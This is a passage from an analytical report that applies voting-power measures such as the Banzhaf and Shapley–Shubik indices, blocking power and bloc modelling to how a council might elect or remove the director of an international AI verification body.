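Without vetoes, any group of ten or more members of the fifteen-seat council wins, which gives 4,944 winning coalitions. If the five permanent members have vetoes, a winning coalition must contain all five and at least five of the ten elected members, which leaves 638.

Heilman (2021), in *Designing Stable Elections*, counts the real Security Council in the same way. There, nine votes are enough, and Heilman finds 848 swings for a permanent member and 84 for an elected one. The ten-vote version is a little stricter:

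| | Any member, no vetoes | Permanent member, five vetoes | Elected member, five vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swings | 2,002 | 638 | 126 |
| Absolute Banzhaf | 0.122 | 0.039 | 0.008 |
| Normalised Banzhaf | 0.067 | 0.143 | 0.028 |
| Shapley–Shubik | 0.067 | 0.192 | 0.004 |
| Blocking power | 0.405 | 1 | 0.197 |
| Initiative power | 0.072 | 0.020 | 0.004 |
| Power to act of the council | 0.151 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

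Adding vetoes lowers the United States' absolute Banzhaf index. Without vetoes, the United States has a swing when exactly nine of the other fourteen members vote yes, which happens in 2,002 of the 16,384 possible combinations of their votes. With vetoes, it has a swing only when the other four permanent members and at least five elected members vote yes. If each member votes by coin flip, the chance that all four permanent members vote yes is one in sixteen. In most of the remaining cases, another permanent member has blocked the candidate, so the American vote cannot change the outcome.

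*The permanent members' Shapley–Shubik index rises.* In every ordering of the voters, exactly one voter completes a winning coalition, so the fifteen values always add up to one and any loss to the elected members is a gain to the permanent ones. An elected member now completes a winning coalition only if it comes tenth and all five permanent members are among the nine before it. The ten elected members together keep 4% of the total, and the five permanent members share the other 96%.

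Without vetoes, about 40% of the winning coalitions would fail if the United States left. A veto would raise that share to 100%, which is the maximum blocking power.

Initiative power falls because the number of losing coalitions rises from 27,824 to 32,130, and far fewer of them need only the United States to win. Most now also lack another permanent member.

So the veto guarantees that the United States can stop a director it dislikes, but makes it much less likely to get one it wants. The absolute Banzhaf index combines these two effects into a single low figure. That figure is easier to interpret using Penrose's original idea, which was to start from how often a voter is on the winning side. This frequency equals one-half plus half the absolute Banzhaf index, and for a permanent member it drops from 56% to 52%. Such a member always wins when it votes no, but the proposals it votes for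 nearly always fail.

The normalised Banzhaf index hides this problem altogether. It more than doubles, from 0.067 to 0.143, although the permanent member's swings fall by two-thirds. Its share rises because the total number of swings in the council falls even faster, from 30,030 to 4,450. Any index whose values must add up to one has the same defect, which is clearest when all the members are equal:

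| Votes needed, fifteen equal members | Normalised Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik | Absolute Banzhaf | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.067 | 0.209 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.067 | 0.122 | 0.151 |
| 12 | 0.067 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| 15 | 0.067 | 0.00006 | 0.00003 |

A delegation that looked only at the second column would think it made no difference whether the council chose its director by simple majority or by unanimity. For this reason, Felsenthal and Machover warn against using the normalised index to compare different rules, even for the same voter. Their example is Ireland, whose normalised index rose when Spain and Portugal joined the European Community in 1986, although its absolute power fell.

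Herne and Nurmi (1993), in *The Distribution of A Priori Voting Power in the EC Council*, noticed that as the quota rises, a party's Shapley–Shubik index peaks where the party first gains a veto, but its normalised Banzhaf index may peak elsewhere. They suggest using the absolute index instead, so that the peaks coincide. That works in some bodies but not in a council of equals, where a member gains its veto at a quota of fifteen, when its absolute index is at its lowest. It is better to divide a party's swings by the number of winning coalitions, as they also suggest, so that a party with a veto always scores 1. This is the same as Coleman's blocking power.

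The council's power to act, meaning the share of possible coalitions that can win, is also worth measuring. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, found the Security Council "nearly immobilized originally" and thought its later enlargement had made it even less able to act. Heilman's counts are consistent with this. Before 1965, when the council had eleven members and needed seven votes, 57 of 2,048 coalitions could win, or 2.8%. Since then the share has been 2.6%. If appointing a director required ten votes, it would be 1.9%.

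### Coin flips and equally likely totals

Those percentages depend on an assumption about how states vote. For the Banzhaf index, the assumption is that each state votes yes or no with equal probability and independently of the others, which makes all 2ⁿ voting patterns equally likely.

The Shapley–Shubik index fits a different model. Each candidate has a level of appeal between 0 and 1, and every level is equally likely. If a candidate's appeal is 0.8, each state votes yes with a probability of 80%. Averaged over all levels of appeal, every total of yes votes from 0 to *n* is equally likely, with a probability of 1/(*n* + 1), and every group of a given size is equally likely to supply the votes. A voter's Shapley–Shubik index is its probability of having a swing under this model. In the fifteen-seat council without vetoes, the other fourteen members are equally likely to cast any number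 of yes votes from 0 to 14. A member has a swing only if the others cast exactly nine, so its index is 1/15.

The models differ enormously about whether a large body can decide anything:

| Body | Passes if states flip coins | Passes if all totals are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 15 states, 10 votes needed | 15.1% | 37.5% |
| The same, with five vetoes | 1.9% | 16.2% |
| 193 states, 129 votes needed | 0.00017% | 33.5% |

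The last row describes a conference of all UN members with a two-thirds rule. If each member voted by flipping a coin, about 96 or 97 would usually vote yes, and 129 or more would do so about twice in a million votes. If every total from 0 to 193 were equally likely, the chance of reaching 129 would be about one in three (65 of the 194 possible totals). Governments sound each other out before they nominate anyone, so coin-flipping describes a real election in a large conference poorly. Lane, who uses the Banzhaf approach, computes a power to act of 0.000021 for the World Trade Organization and concludes that bodies with such low figures are likely to become paralysed. But the figure reflects only how much agreement the rule requires, so it can't show how often members will fail to agree.

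Leech (1989), in *Power Indices and Probabilistic Voting Assumptions*, worked out what each index assumes about how voters vote. Philip Straffin had derived the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices from probability models in the 1970s. For the Banzhaf index, he assumed that each voter independently draws its own probability of voting yes, with all values equally likely. Leech proved that the voters can draw from any distributions, as long as the draws are independent and each distribution averages one-half. One state's probability of voting yes might always be close to zero or one, while another's was always one-half. The Shapley–Shubik index requires all voters to share a single probability, with every value equally likely.

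Leech calls the Banzhaf assumptions much less restrictive than the Shapley–Shubik ones, which is true of the shape of the distributions. But the Banzhaf assumption of independence is a strong one for governments that consult each other, while the common probability in the Shapley–Shubik model allows for candidates who are popular or unpopular with everyone. Any two states vote the same way half the time under the Banzhaf model and two-thirds of the time under the Shapley–Shubik model. Neither model therefore lets a pair of states disagree more often than they agree, as the United States and China might when one of them is backing a candidate.

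The choice of model also affects blocking power, which Coleman defined by counting coalitions equally. In the conference of 193, each state has a blocking power of about 0.35, the same as Lane's figure for a member of the World Trade Organization. Taken at face value, this means Tuvalu could have stopped a third of the decisions that passed. The figure is so high because, when states vote independently and are equally likely to vote yes or no, a motion that passes usually does so by very few votes. Just over half of the winning coalitions have exactly 129 members, any one of which could have defeated the motion by changing its vote. If all totals of yes votes are equally likely, most successful motions pass comfortably, and the same calculation gives about 0.01. A voter with a veto has a blocking power of 1 however states are assumed to vote, because every winning coalition contains it. Lower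 values depend on the voting model and are safest for comparing rules in bodies of similar size.

### Influence or a share of a prize

The two indices also come from different ideas of power, which Felsenthal, Machover and William Zwicker named *I-power* and *P-power* in 1998. I-power is a voter's influence over whether a proposal passes. P-power is the share a voter can expect of a fixed prize that the winners divide among themselves. Felsenthal and Machover think the absolute Banzhaf index measures I-power and the Shapley–Shubik index, if it measures anything, measures P-power. In *Voting power measurement* (2005), they trace how later writers came to treat influence like money that voters could add up and share out.

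They favor the absolute Banzhaf index because, they argue, most public decisions have no prize of this kind. A voter supports a policy because it wants the policy, and the result affects everyone, including those who voted against it. Voters seeking a prize must also agree in advance how to split it, and in a secret ballot nobody can check whether they voted as promised. They illustrate influence with a wager. Suppose someone will gain £1 million if a council passes a motion and lose £1 million if it doesn't, and knows only the voting rule. The most that person should pay to control one member's vote is the member's absolute Banzhaf index times £1 million. That is about £122,000 for a vote in the fifteen-seat council without vetoes, and £39,000 for a permanent member's vote once all five have vetoes.

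The price of a veto is the same whether the buyer wants the motion to pass or fail, though a veto seems to be worth more than that, particularly to someone who wants the motion to fail. If the other members flip coins, the council with five vetoes rejects 98% of motions anyway, so buying a certain rejection adds little. The calculation is sound, but the low value it gives a veto depends on assuming coin flips. A veto would be worth much more to Washington if it expected a Chinese candidate to have broad support.

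Defenders of the Shapley–Shubik index argue, as Napel explains, that proposals usually aren't fixed before voting begins. The keenest supporters join first, and the last voter needed is the least enthusiastic, so the others have to win it over with concessions on the details. A voter's chance of being the last one needed is then a reasonable measure of its power. The index gives equal weight to every order in which voters might join because we don't know who will be keen on what. An AI treaty's director could well be chosen this way, since a candidate can offer different states different deputies or inspection priorities.

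Haimanko (2025), in *On subgame consistency of the Shapley-Shubik power index*, defends the index as a possible measure of influence even when there is no prize to divide. Earlier justifications mostly assumed that the values add up to one, which made the index look like a way of dividing something. Haimanko replaces that assumption with a condition about members who drop out. The condition applies to rules under which nobody has a veto. It requires a voter's power in the full game to equal the average of its power over all the games formed by removing one member without changing the number of votes needed, counting zero for the game from which the voter itself is missing. The Shapley–Shubik index always meets this condition. In the fifteen-seat council, each member has 1/14 in fourteen of the reduced games and zero in one, which averages to 1/15. Haimanko proves that an index that meets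 two standard conditions, and meets this one in at least some games, must be the Shapley–Shubik index.

A measure of influence may not need to meet the condition. When a member drops out and the quota stays at ten, passing anything becomes harder, so one would expect every remaining member to have less influence over the result. The absolute Banzhaf index does fall, from 0.122 to 0.087 for each of the fourteen who remain. The condition also does not apply to removing a member with a veto, because the council could then pass nothing.

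*The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2022) sets out five conditions that a measure should satisfy when some voters can veto. The Banzhaf index fails four and the Shapley–Shubik index fails two. Under one condition, if a group of ten voters can pass any proposal and one of them has a veto, that voter should have at least a tenth of a dictator's power, which is 1. In the fifteen-seat council, a permanent member with a veto has a Shapley–Shubik index of 0.192, which meets this condition, and an absolute Banzhaf index of 0.039, which does not.

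The Shapley–Shubik index fails a condition that Felsenthal and Machover had already used against it. Adding a voter who can only veto should not change how the existing voters compare with each other, because they all need its consent equally. In the old European Council, Germany's Shapley–Shubik index was 1.56 times Belgium's. If the six countries had given an outsider a veto, that ratio would have fallen to 1.50, while the ratio of their Banzhaf indices would have stayed at 1.67. Under the Shapley–Shubik index, giving Washington a veto in an AI treaty could therefore appear to change the balance between, for example, India and Kenya, even though their relative power had not changed.

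Abizadeh and Vetta favour their own Recursive Measure, which gives a voter partial credit for results it helped to bring about but could not have changed alone. The measure satisfies all five conditions, but it is a single number, so a government that cares about blocking and appointing separately would have to split it into those two parts. Measuring blocking power separately also answers most of their objection to the Banzhaf index. A voter with a veto then always scores 1, the same as a dictator, so the blocking measure meets the four conditions that the Banzhaf index fails, at least for vetoes over approval.

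Some researchers avoid the dispute by calculating both indices. Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor (2025) do this in *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* because they think each index has its own justification, and they report a rare case in which the two rank countries differently. Calculating both is a useful check when the indices broadly agree. But when the permanent members gain vetoes, one index rises and the other falls, so reporting both doesn't settle the dispute.

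Whether the election of a director involves a prize is less clear than Felsenthal and Machover's general case suggests. They record that Coleman rejected the idea of a prize for ordinary decisions but made an exception for party conventions that nominate a candidate, because the winner has spoils to hand out to the delegations that backed them. The director of an AI verification body would also have some to hand out, such as deputies' posts, senior jobs and perhaps the location of a laboratory. An elected member of the council with few AI chips of its own might care more about these than about who inspects whom. The Shapley–Shubik index suits that member's position fairly well. The member's index falls from 0.067 to 0.004 when the permanent members gain vetoes, which suggests that it could then get little in exchange for its vote.

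For the United States and China, the spoils matter much less than what the director does in office. The consequences affect every member, whether or not it voted for the winner, and no government can transfer its share of them to another. A failed vote also matters to the two powers because it can keep a director in office or leave the post empty, whereas in the prize model nobody gets anything when a motion fails. Measures of influence are therefore the better choice for the questions the two powers would ask.

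### Measuring capture

A state's *capture power* is its ability to install its own candidate or remove a director it dislikes. Both require the council to pass a motion, so initiative power is the natural measure, but it has a flaw when only one state has a veto. Suppose the United States alone could veto a director, with ten votes still needed. Its initiative power would rise from 0.072 to 0.119, even though the veto would not make it easier to install an American candidate. When the United States votes yes, the council would pass the motion in 3,473 of the 16,384 ways the others can vote, the same number as without the veto. Initiative power rises because coalitions of ten or more other states, which could win without the United States before, would now need its vote. The veto would let the United States block other countries' candidates, which is valuable but is not capture power.

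For this reason initiative power needs a companion, the number of outside votes that a state or bloc still has to find. This number needs no model of how states vote. A single member of the fifteen-seat council needs nine others, and a bloc of four would need six. It is a crude measure, since it treats a vote from a close ally and a vote from a rival as equally hard to get, so where the rule makes particular votes compulsory the analyst should name them. The three versions of the council then look like this for the United States:

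| Ten votes needed, and | Blocking power | Initiative power | Outside votes needed | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no vetoes | 0.405 | 0.072 | any 9 | 0.151 |
| a veto for the United States only | 1 | 0.119 | any 9 | 0.106 |
| a veto for all five permanent members | 1 | 0.020 | 9, including China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom | 0.019 |

If no member has a veto, the United States could elect a director with any of 2,002 sets of nine partners. If five members have vetoes, the number of sets falls to 252, all of which include China.

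An analyst advising on such a treaty should use blocking power to show who has a veto. To show who could capture the post, the analyst should use initiative power together with the number of outside votes a government would need. Both should always be reported with the power to act, because a blocking power of 1 means something different when a tenth of all voting patterns would pass a proposal than when only a fiftieth would. In the second case, a government is more likely to end up with no director than with a bad one. The Shapley–Shubik index is worth adding when the dispute is over who gets the deputies' posts. The normalised Banzhaf index is safe only for comparing members under the same voting rule.

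If removal follows a different rule, the analyst should calculate all of these measures again for the removal vote. A government that wants to keep a friendly director in office should look at its blocking power in that vote.

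## Deciding which states vote together

A government that needs ten votes in the fifteen-seat council must find nine others if it acts alone, but only five more if four allies always vote with it. Any figure for its capture power therefore depends on which states the analyst counts as its allies. The usual model has a US-aligned bloc, a Chinese-aligned bloc and some unaligned states. A *bloc* is a group of states the analyst assumes will vote the same way. No state has voted on the director of an AI verification body, so the analyst has to infer the blocs from votes on other matters and from the AI groups that governments have joined.

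### Votes in the UN General Assembly

The General Assembly publishes how each of its 193 members votes on dozens of resolutions a year. The simplest way to use this record is to count how often two states vote alike, but that figure changes with the agenda. If the Assembly votes on more resolutions about the Palestinians one year, the United States will agree with most states less often, even if no government has changed its position.

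In 2017 the political scientists Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten dealt with this problem by estimating an *ideal point* for each state in each year, which is its position on a single scale. Their model gives every resolution two dividing points on the scale, which separate the states likely to vote yes, abstain and vote no. It also estimates how sharply each resolution divides states at opposite ends. They choose the positions and dividing points that best fit the recorded votes. They keep the dividing points fixed for resolutions that the Assembly votes on year after year in almost the same words. If a state moves from yes to abstaining on one of these, the model attributes the change to the state and not to the agenda.

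An analyst can then measure each state's distance from the United States and from China. If the two distances differ by more than a chosen margin, the analyst assigns the state to the nearer country; otherwise, the state counts as unaligned. The data do not determine the margin, so several are worth trying.

These estimates are the best general evidence available, because they cover nearly every state and governments cannot easily fake decades of votes. They are weaker evidence of how states would vote on an inspectorate's director. Most Assembly resolutions are only recommendations, so a government risks little by voting for one. China also votes with the large majority of developing countries on many subjects, so a state can be close to China on the scale because both want more development aid, without wanting China's candidate to run an inspectorate.

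The Assembly recently voted to appoint forty experts to a scientific panel on AI for a term that began on 12 February 2026. The United Nations reports 117 votes in favour, 2 against (the United States and Paraguay) and 2 abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The other 72 members do not appear in the count. According to The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*, American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

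Only Paraguay voted with the United States, but it would be a mistake to build blocs from this vote alone. The panel provides scientific advice and cannot inspect data centres, so supporting it did not threaten Washington. The vote does show that America's allies will oppose the United States on an AI appointment when the stakes are low, which is a reason to doubt any model in which they always vote with it.

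### Membership of the rival AI groups

Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) records that seven countries signed its declaration at the launch in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) describes the initiative as an effort to reduce global dependence on China.

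This is good evidence about whom a government wants to buy chips from, but weaker evidence about how it would vote. The opportunity statement, reproduced in the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, covers regulation that favours innovation, supply chains and private investment, but contains no promise to vote together. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, called the group "very flexible" in an interview for IANS's *AI security* (2026). The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that he also said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". A body that verifies limits on AI would exist to restrict it, so some members of Pax Silica might not join, and those that did could disagree about what the director should do.

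The obvious list of states that might vote with China is the membership of WAICO, China's new AI organisation. SESEC records that eight more states, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, had joined the original 29 by August. In November, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) put the number of founding members at 38 and reported that China was the first to approve the agreement. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The other governments had therefore signed the agreement but not yet approved it.

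An analyst who put every member of WAICO in a Chinese bloc would greatly overstate China's support. The members include Belarus and Iran, but also Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Malaysia. WAICO is meant mostly to provide training, share technology and match countries that need AI with suppliers, so a poor country has good reason to join whatever it thinks of China's foreign policy. An Asian diplomat quoted by TNW said that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries" that are falling behind in AI.

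### States that appear on both lists

Kazakhstan belongs to both groups, as a founder of WAICO and one of the Pax Silica members that The National names. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) records that Zhaslan Madiyev, Kazakhstan's minister for AI, signed the Shanghai agreement, and the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership* reports that he also signed the American-led opportunity statement in Washington. None of the other 20 Pax Silica members that The National names is on SESEC's list, but the newspaper counts 24 members in total, so there may be other overlaps among the three it doesn't name.

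Kazakhstan does not fit well into either bloc of a two-bloc model. If it held an elected seat, the analyst could assign it to the United States, to China or to neither. If the United States already had four reliable allies on the council, adding Kazakhstan would give the US bloc a sixth vote, enough for a veto. Assigning Kazakhstan to China instead would remove that veto, even though no government's views had changed.

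The safest default is to treat a state on both lists as unaligned, since its government has made an effort to avoid choosing a side. The analyst should then repeat the calculation with that state in each bloc. If the results differ much, the analyst should report that they depend on how that state, Kazakhstan for example, is classified.

### Merging a bloc into one voter

The simplest way to model a bloc is to replace its members with one voter that casts all their votes. Strand and Rapkin did this for the Executive Board of the International Monetary Fund, grouping countries into hypothetical regional blocs and computing Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices. The United States had the most power in almost every scenario, though a European bloc could overtake it unless the United States formed an Asia-Pacific bloc. Strand and Rapkin assumed that neighbouring countries want similar things, so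 their results describe what such blocs could do and don't predict that they will form.

Suppose three states on the fifteen-seat council merge. The bloc decides the result when seven, eight or nine of the other twelve states vote yes. With fewer than seven, even its three votes are not enough, and with ten or more the others can win without it. Seven yes votes can occur in 792 ways, eight in 495 and nine in 220. That makes 1,507 of 4,096 possible patterns, or an absolute Banzhaf index of 0.368. Separately, each of the three has an index of 0.122, and these add up to 0.367. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

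| States in the bloc | Absolute Banzhaf when merged | Total when separate | Blocking power | Initiative power | Outside votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.122 | 0.122 | 0.405 | 0.072 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.726 | 0.147 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.368 | 0.367 | 0.905 | 0.231 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.494 | 0.489 | 0.977 | 0.331 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.622 | 0.611 | 0.997 | 0.452 | 5 |
| 6 | 0.746 | 0.733 | 1 | 0.595 | 4 |

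Merging increases the states' power by more than a comparison with the total for separate states suggests. That total adds up the probabilities of events that overlap. When exactly ten states vote yes, all ten have a swing at once, and the total counts each swing separately. The probability that at least one of three separate states has a swing is 21.4%, whereas the three acting together can change the result 37% of the time.

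For two states, the merged index always equals the sum of the separate ones, in any voting game. Suppose the pair switches from no to yes one state at a time. If the joint switch changes the result, exactly one of the two steps changes it, whichever state goes first, so every swing of the merged pair corresponds to two individual swings. The pair therefore has half as many swings as its members had between them (2,002 instead of 4,004 in the council), but there are also half as many ways for the other states to vote, so the index equals the sum. When a third state joins the pair, it adds its own index, calculated with the other two already voting together, which is 0.124.

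The Shapley–Shubik index rises more, from 0.200 to 0.231 for three states that merge and from 0.400 to 0.600 for six. Six merged states decide the result whenever between four and nine of the other nine states vote yes. These are six of the ten possible totals, and the index treats every total as equally likely.

Blocking power approaches 1 well before the bloc has a veto. Five merged states score 0.997 because the index treats ten governments' votes as coin flips, which almost never all come up the same way. But ten governments that all like a candidate could easily agree. An analyst should therefore report that five states lack a veto and six have one, rather than rely on the difference between 0.997 and 1.

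Merging states into a single voter assumes that they always vote together, even for candidates some of them dislike. Governments can come close to this when voting is public and the leading state can punish defectors. In a secret ballot, a state can promise Washington its vote and then vote for a different candidate. Members will then vote together only if they prefer the same candidate or care more about unity than about who wins.

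### Keeping the members separate in a prior union

In 1977, the mathematician Guillermo Owen developed another approach, which uses *prior unions*, groups of voters who have agreed to act together but remain separate voters in the calculation. Owen's value starts from the orderings in the Shapley–Shubik index and keeps only those in which the members of each union appear consecutively. A voter's value is the share of these orderings in which it completes a winning coalition.

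Owen also produced a Banzhaf version. A state's index is the probability that it has a swing when its partners vote independently and every other union votes as one.

The four-voter election from earlier, with a quota of 6 and votes of 4, 3, 2 and 1, is small enough to show how both work. Suppose the United States and the Europeans form a union, which gives them exactly 6 votes:

| | Shapley–Shubik, no union | Owen's value | Absolute Banzhaf, no union | Banzhaf version |
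|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5/12 | 7/12 | 5/8 | 5/8 |
| China | 3/12 | 0 | 3/8 | 0 |
| Europeans | 3/12 | 5/12 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Rest of the world | 1/12 | 0 | 1/8 | 0 |

Merging the United States and the Europeans into one voter would give that bloc all the power but would not show how they share it. Owen's value divides the power 7 to 5 in favor of the United States because, without the Europeans, it could win with China alone, while the Europeans without the United States would need both China and the rest of the world. This division is useful for judging whose candidate the union will back or whose official will become deputy director.

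The Banzhaf version leaves both partners' measured power unchanged and reduces the outsiders' power to zero. A state's own alliance doesn't increase its power, because the calculation assumes that its partners may still vote against it. Europe's power is therefore calculated as if the United States might vote against it, while China's is calculated as if the United States and Europe always vote together. Both assumptions can't be true of the same alliance, though they may describe how governments see it.

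Owen's value is worth the extra work mainly when members have different voting weights or when some have vetoes. If every member has one vote and no veto, the members of a union are interchangeable, so they share its power equally. In a union of six, each member has a value of 0.1, and each of the nine outsiders has 0.044.

Neither version fully accounts for a secret ballot. Owen's value fits a union whose members bargain first and then keep their agreement, and its division of power among them depends on what each could gain by leaving. If nobody can see how members vote, a member can take its share of the bargain and still vote for the other candidate. The Banzhaf version allows for such defections within a state's own union but assumes that the members of every other union vote together.

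### Giving members correlated votes

A third method keeps every state as a separate voter but changes how likely states are to vote alike. Two allies may vote alike 80% of the time, for example, instead of half the time as in the coin-flip model. The winning coalitions stay the same, but some of them become more likely to form.

Hosli, Moody and colleagues (2011), in *Squaring the Circle?*, used this method to test figures for the Security Council. They estimated correlations among the five permanent members from General Assembly votes between 1946 and 2002, and assumed that the elected members voted independently because the elected membership changes every year. They found two groups, one of the United States, the United Kingdom and France, and the other of Russia and China. To their surprise, the correlations made almost no difference to the council's probability of passing a resolution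 or to the members' power, because agreement within each group and disagreement between the groups largely cancelled out, and the elected members outnumbered the permanent ones.

A version with extreme correlations shows how the two effects pull in opposite directions. Take the fifteen-seat council with ten votes needed and no vetoes, and let the ten elected members flip coins:

| Votes of the five permanent members | Probability of passing a decision |
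|---|---|
| All independent | 0.151 |
| Two solid groups, independent of each other | 0.213 |
| Two solid groups that always oppose each other | 0.113 |

When each group votes as one, large majorities are more likely, which helps decisions pass, but opposition between the groups always splits the five permanent members' votes three to two, which makes passing harder. With moderate correlations, the result could easily stay close to 0.151. Applying this finding to an AI body would be risky, because the elected members in Hosli and colleagues' analysis belong to no group. If several elected states also voted with the United States or China, correlations would affect more of the council. If each permanent member had a veto and the two groups always opposed each other, the council could pass nothing.

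Correlated votes are also the best way to represent imperfect discipline. Suppose six states agree on a common position, but each independently votes against it one time in ten, while the other nine vote yes or no with equal probability. With perfect discipline, changing the bloc's position from no to yes raises the probability of passing by 0.746, which is the bloc's absolute Banzhaf index. With occasional defections, the increase is 0.596.

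Defections do more damage to a veto. Six states voting no can stop a candidate whom all nine others support, but a single defector gives that candidate a tenth vote. The bloc has a calculated blocking power of 1, but if each member independently defects one time in ten, it would fail to stop such a candidate 47% of the time. Defections are more likely in a secret ballot because no one can trace them, so a bloc that expects a secret ballot should want a seventh member.

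The drawback is that the analyst needs a source for the correlations, and Hosli and colleagues warn that past voting may be a poor guide to the future. They quote a count of vetoes in which the Soviet Union cast 105 before 1970 and the United States cast none, because it could usually gather enough votes to defeat a proposal without one. Between 1970 and the mid-1990s, the United States cast 70 and Moscow 19. An analyst who estimated alignments in 1965 would have predicted the next thirty years of voting badly.

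### Two paradoxes

When voters combine their votes, a power index can give the new bloc less power than one of them had alone. Kaniovski and Kurz (2018) describe this *bloc paradox* in *Representation-Compatible Power Indices*. It can occur with the normalised Banzhaf index but not with the Shapley–Shubik index.

It would take only one more seat on the council. Suppose there are sixteen seats, so that a two-thirds majority is eleven votes. A US-aligned bloc has six, a Chinese-aligned bloc has five and the remaining five states have one each. Then one of these states joins the US-aligned bloc:

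| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| US-aligned bloc, votes | 6 | 7 |
| Its swings | 33 of 64 | 17 of 32 |
| Its absolute Banzhaf index | 0.516 | 0.531 |
| All voters' swings together | 69 | 36 |
| Its normalised Banzhaf index | 0.478 | 0.472 |

When the US-aligned bloc grows from six states to seven, it becomes more likely to decide the result, but its share of all swings falls because each remaining unaligned state now has a swing in one case out of 32, up from one in 64. Without China's bloc, a bloc of six can win only if all five unaligned states join it, while a bloc of seven needs all four that remain. The coalition is more likely to form when it needs four unaligned states instead of five, and each of the four is essential to it.

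The paradox is a fault in the share, and Washington would be foolish to turn away an ally because of it. A bloc's absolute index cannot fall in this way, because each state that joins adds its own index to the bloc's. In this example the bloc's initiative power also rises, from 0.347 to 0.362, and the bloc has a veto with or without the ally.

Steven Brams, an American political scientist, described a *paradox of quarrelling members* in the 1970s, in which two voters seem to gain power by refusing to vote together. Suppose the United States has 3 votes, China and India have 2 each, and a candidate needs 5. The United States can win with either or both of the others. It has a swing in all three of these coalitions, and China and India have one swing each, so the normalised Banzhaf indices are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. If China and India refuse to support the same candidate, the coalition of all three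 can no longer form. The United States loses one swing and the others lose none, which raises the indices of China and India to 1/4 each.

Yet neither of them can elect anyone it could not elect before. Their shares rise only because the United States has lost its third swing. In the fifteen-seat council with equal votes, a quarrel between the United States and China doesn't give either of them even this illusory gain. If the two never support the same candidate, 2,564 of the 4,944 winning coalitions remain. Each has a swing in 715 of them, down from 2,002, and its normalised index falls from 0.067 to 0.042. The other thirteen states gain, because any majority without one of the rivals needs more of them.

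### The five-four-six council

The calculations for the different voting rules need one fixed set of blocs, so that a change in the results comes from the rule and not from a change in alliances. The standard case has these fifteen seats:

| Group | Seats | Members |
|---|---|---|
| US-aligned | 5 | United States, United Kingdom, France and two elected states |
| Chinese-aligned | 4 | China, Russia and two elected states |
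| Unaligned | 6 | six elected states, each voting separately |

The permanent members are in the groups that Hosli and colleagues found in the General Assembly data. Russia is also a founder of WAICO, and the United Kingdom was one of the first seven signatories of Pax Silica. The case for France is weaker. The National does not name France as a member of Pax Silica, although the EU is one, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) describes the signature as an EU commitment to cooperate on AI and supply chains. More importantly, France abstained in 2002 when the United States had the head of the chemical weapons inspectorate removed. That vote is more like the election of an AI director than most General Assembly resolutions are, and the American bloc would have been one vote short in it.

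The division of the elected seats between blocs is a guess based partly on how the Security Council fills its own. According to Hosli and colleagues, three of the Security Council's ten elected seats usually go to Africa, two to Asia, two to Latin America, one to Eastern Europe, and two to Western Europe and other states such as Australia and Canada. If the AI council followed this pattern, the two Western seats would probably go to American allies. WAICO's members other than China and Russia make up about 18% of the UN's membership, so their proportional share of the other eight seats would be one or two.

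One could easily argue for different numbers. Japan, South Korea or the Philippines could win an Asian seat and give the United States a sixth vote, enough for a veto under a ten-vote rule. Brazil or Kenya could hold a seat as a member of WAICO and still not vote with China. Because elected seats would change hands every year, no division of votes would last long.

The unaligned states may not vote independently of each other either. At the vote on the scientific panel, Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a caucus of developing countries that often takes common positions at the UN. Six unaligned states voting together could block a director, just as a solid American bloc of six could. Unaligned states could also be willing to trade their votes for benefits such as aid. Hosli and colleagues cite research by Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker, who found that American aid to a country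 rises by an average of 59% when it takes an elected seat on the Security Council.

The five-four-six council is therefore an illustration, not a forecast. It gives the United States one more ally than China and leaves the largest group unaligned. This split is plausible, but its main use is to hold the alliances constant while the voting rule changes. The calculations treat each aligned group as a single voter, with no defections, so they show the most that five or four votes can achieve. Anyone applying them to a real council should move one state at a time between the groups, starting with any state that has signed up with both powers.

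## Consensus, two-thirds and majorities in two groups of states

The alliances in the five-four-six council are fixed, so any difference between two results must come from the voting rule. The simplest rules give every state one vote. They differ in how many votes a decision needs and in whether particular states must be among those voting for it.

### Consensus

The council of two in the November draft can vote in four ways: both yes, only the United States, only China, or neither. It appoints a director only when both vote yes, so its power to act is 1/4. Either state can defeat that single winning coalition by leaving it, so each has a blocking power of 1. The United States can turn one of the three losing coalitions into a winning one by joining China when China alone votes yes. Its initiative power is therefore 1/3, and so is China's.

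Every member that joins such a council brings another veto. It also doubles the number of ways the council can vote, and only one of them appoints anybody:

| Members | Voting patterns | Power to act | Blocking power of each | Initiative power of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.125 | 1 | 1/7 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.031 | 1 | 1/31 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 0.00003 | 1 | 1/32,767 |

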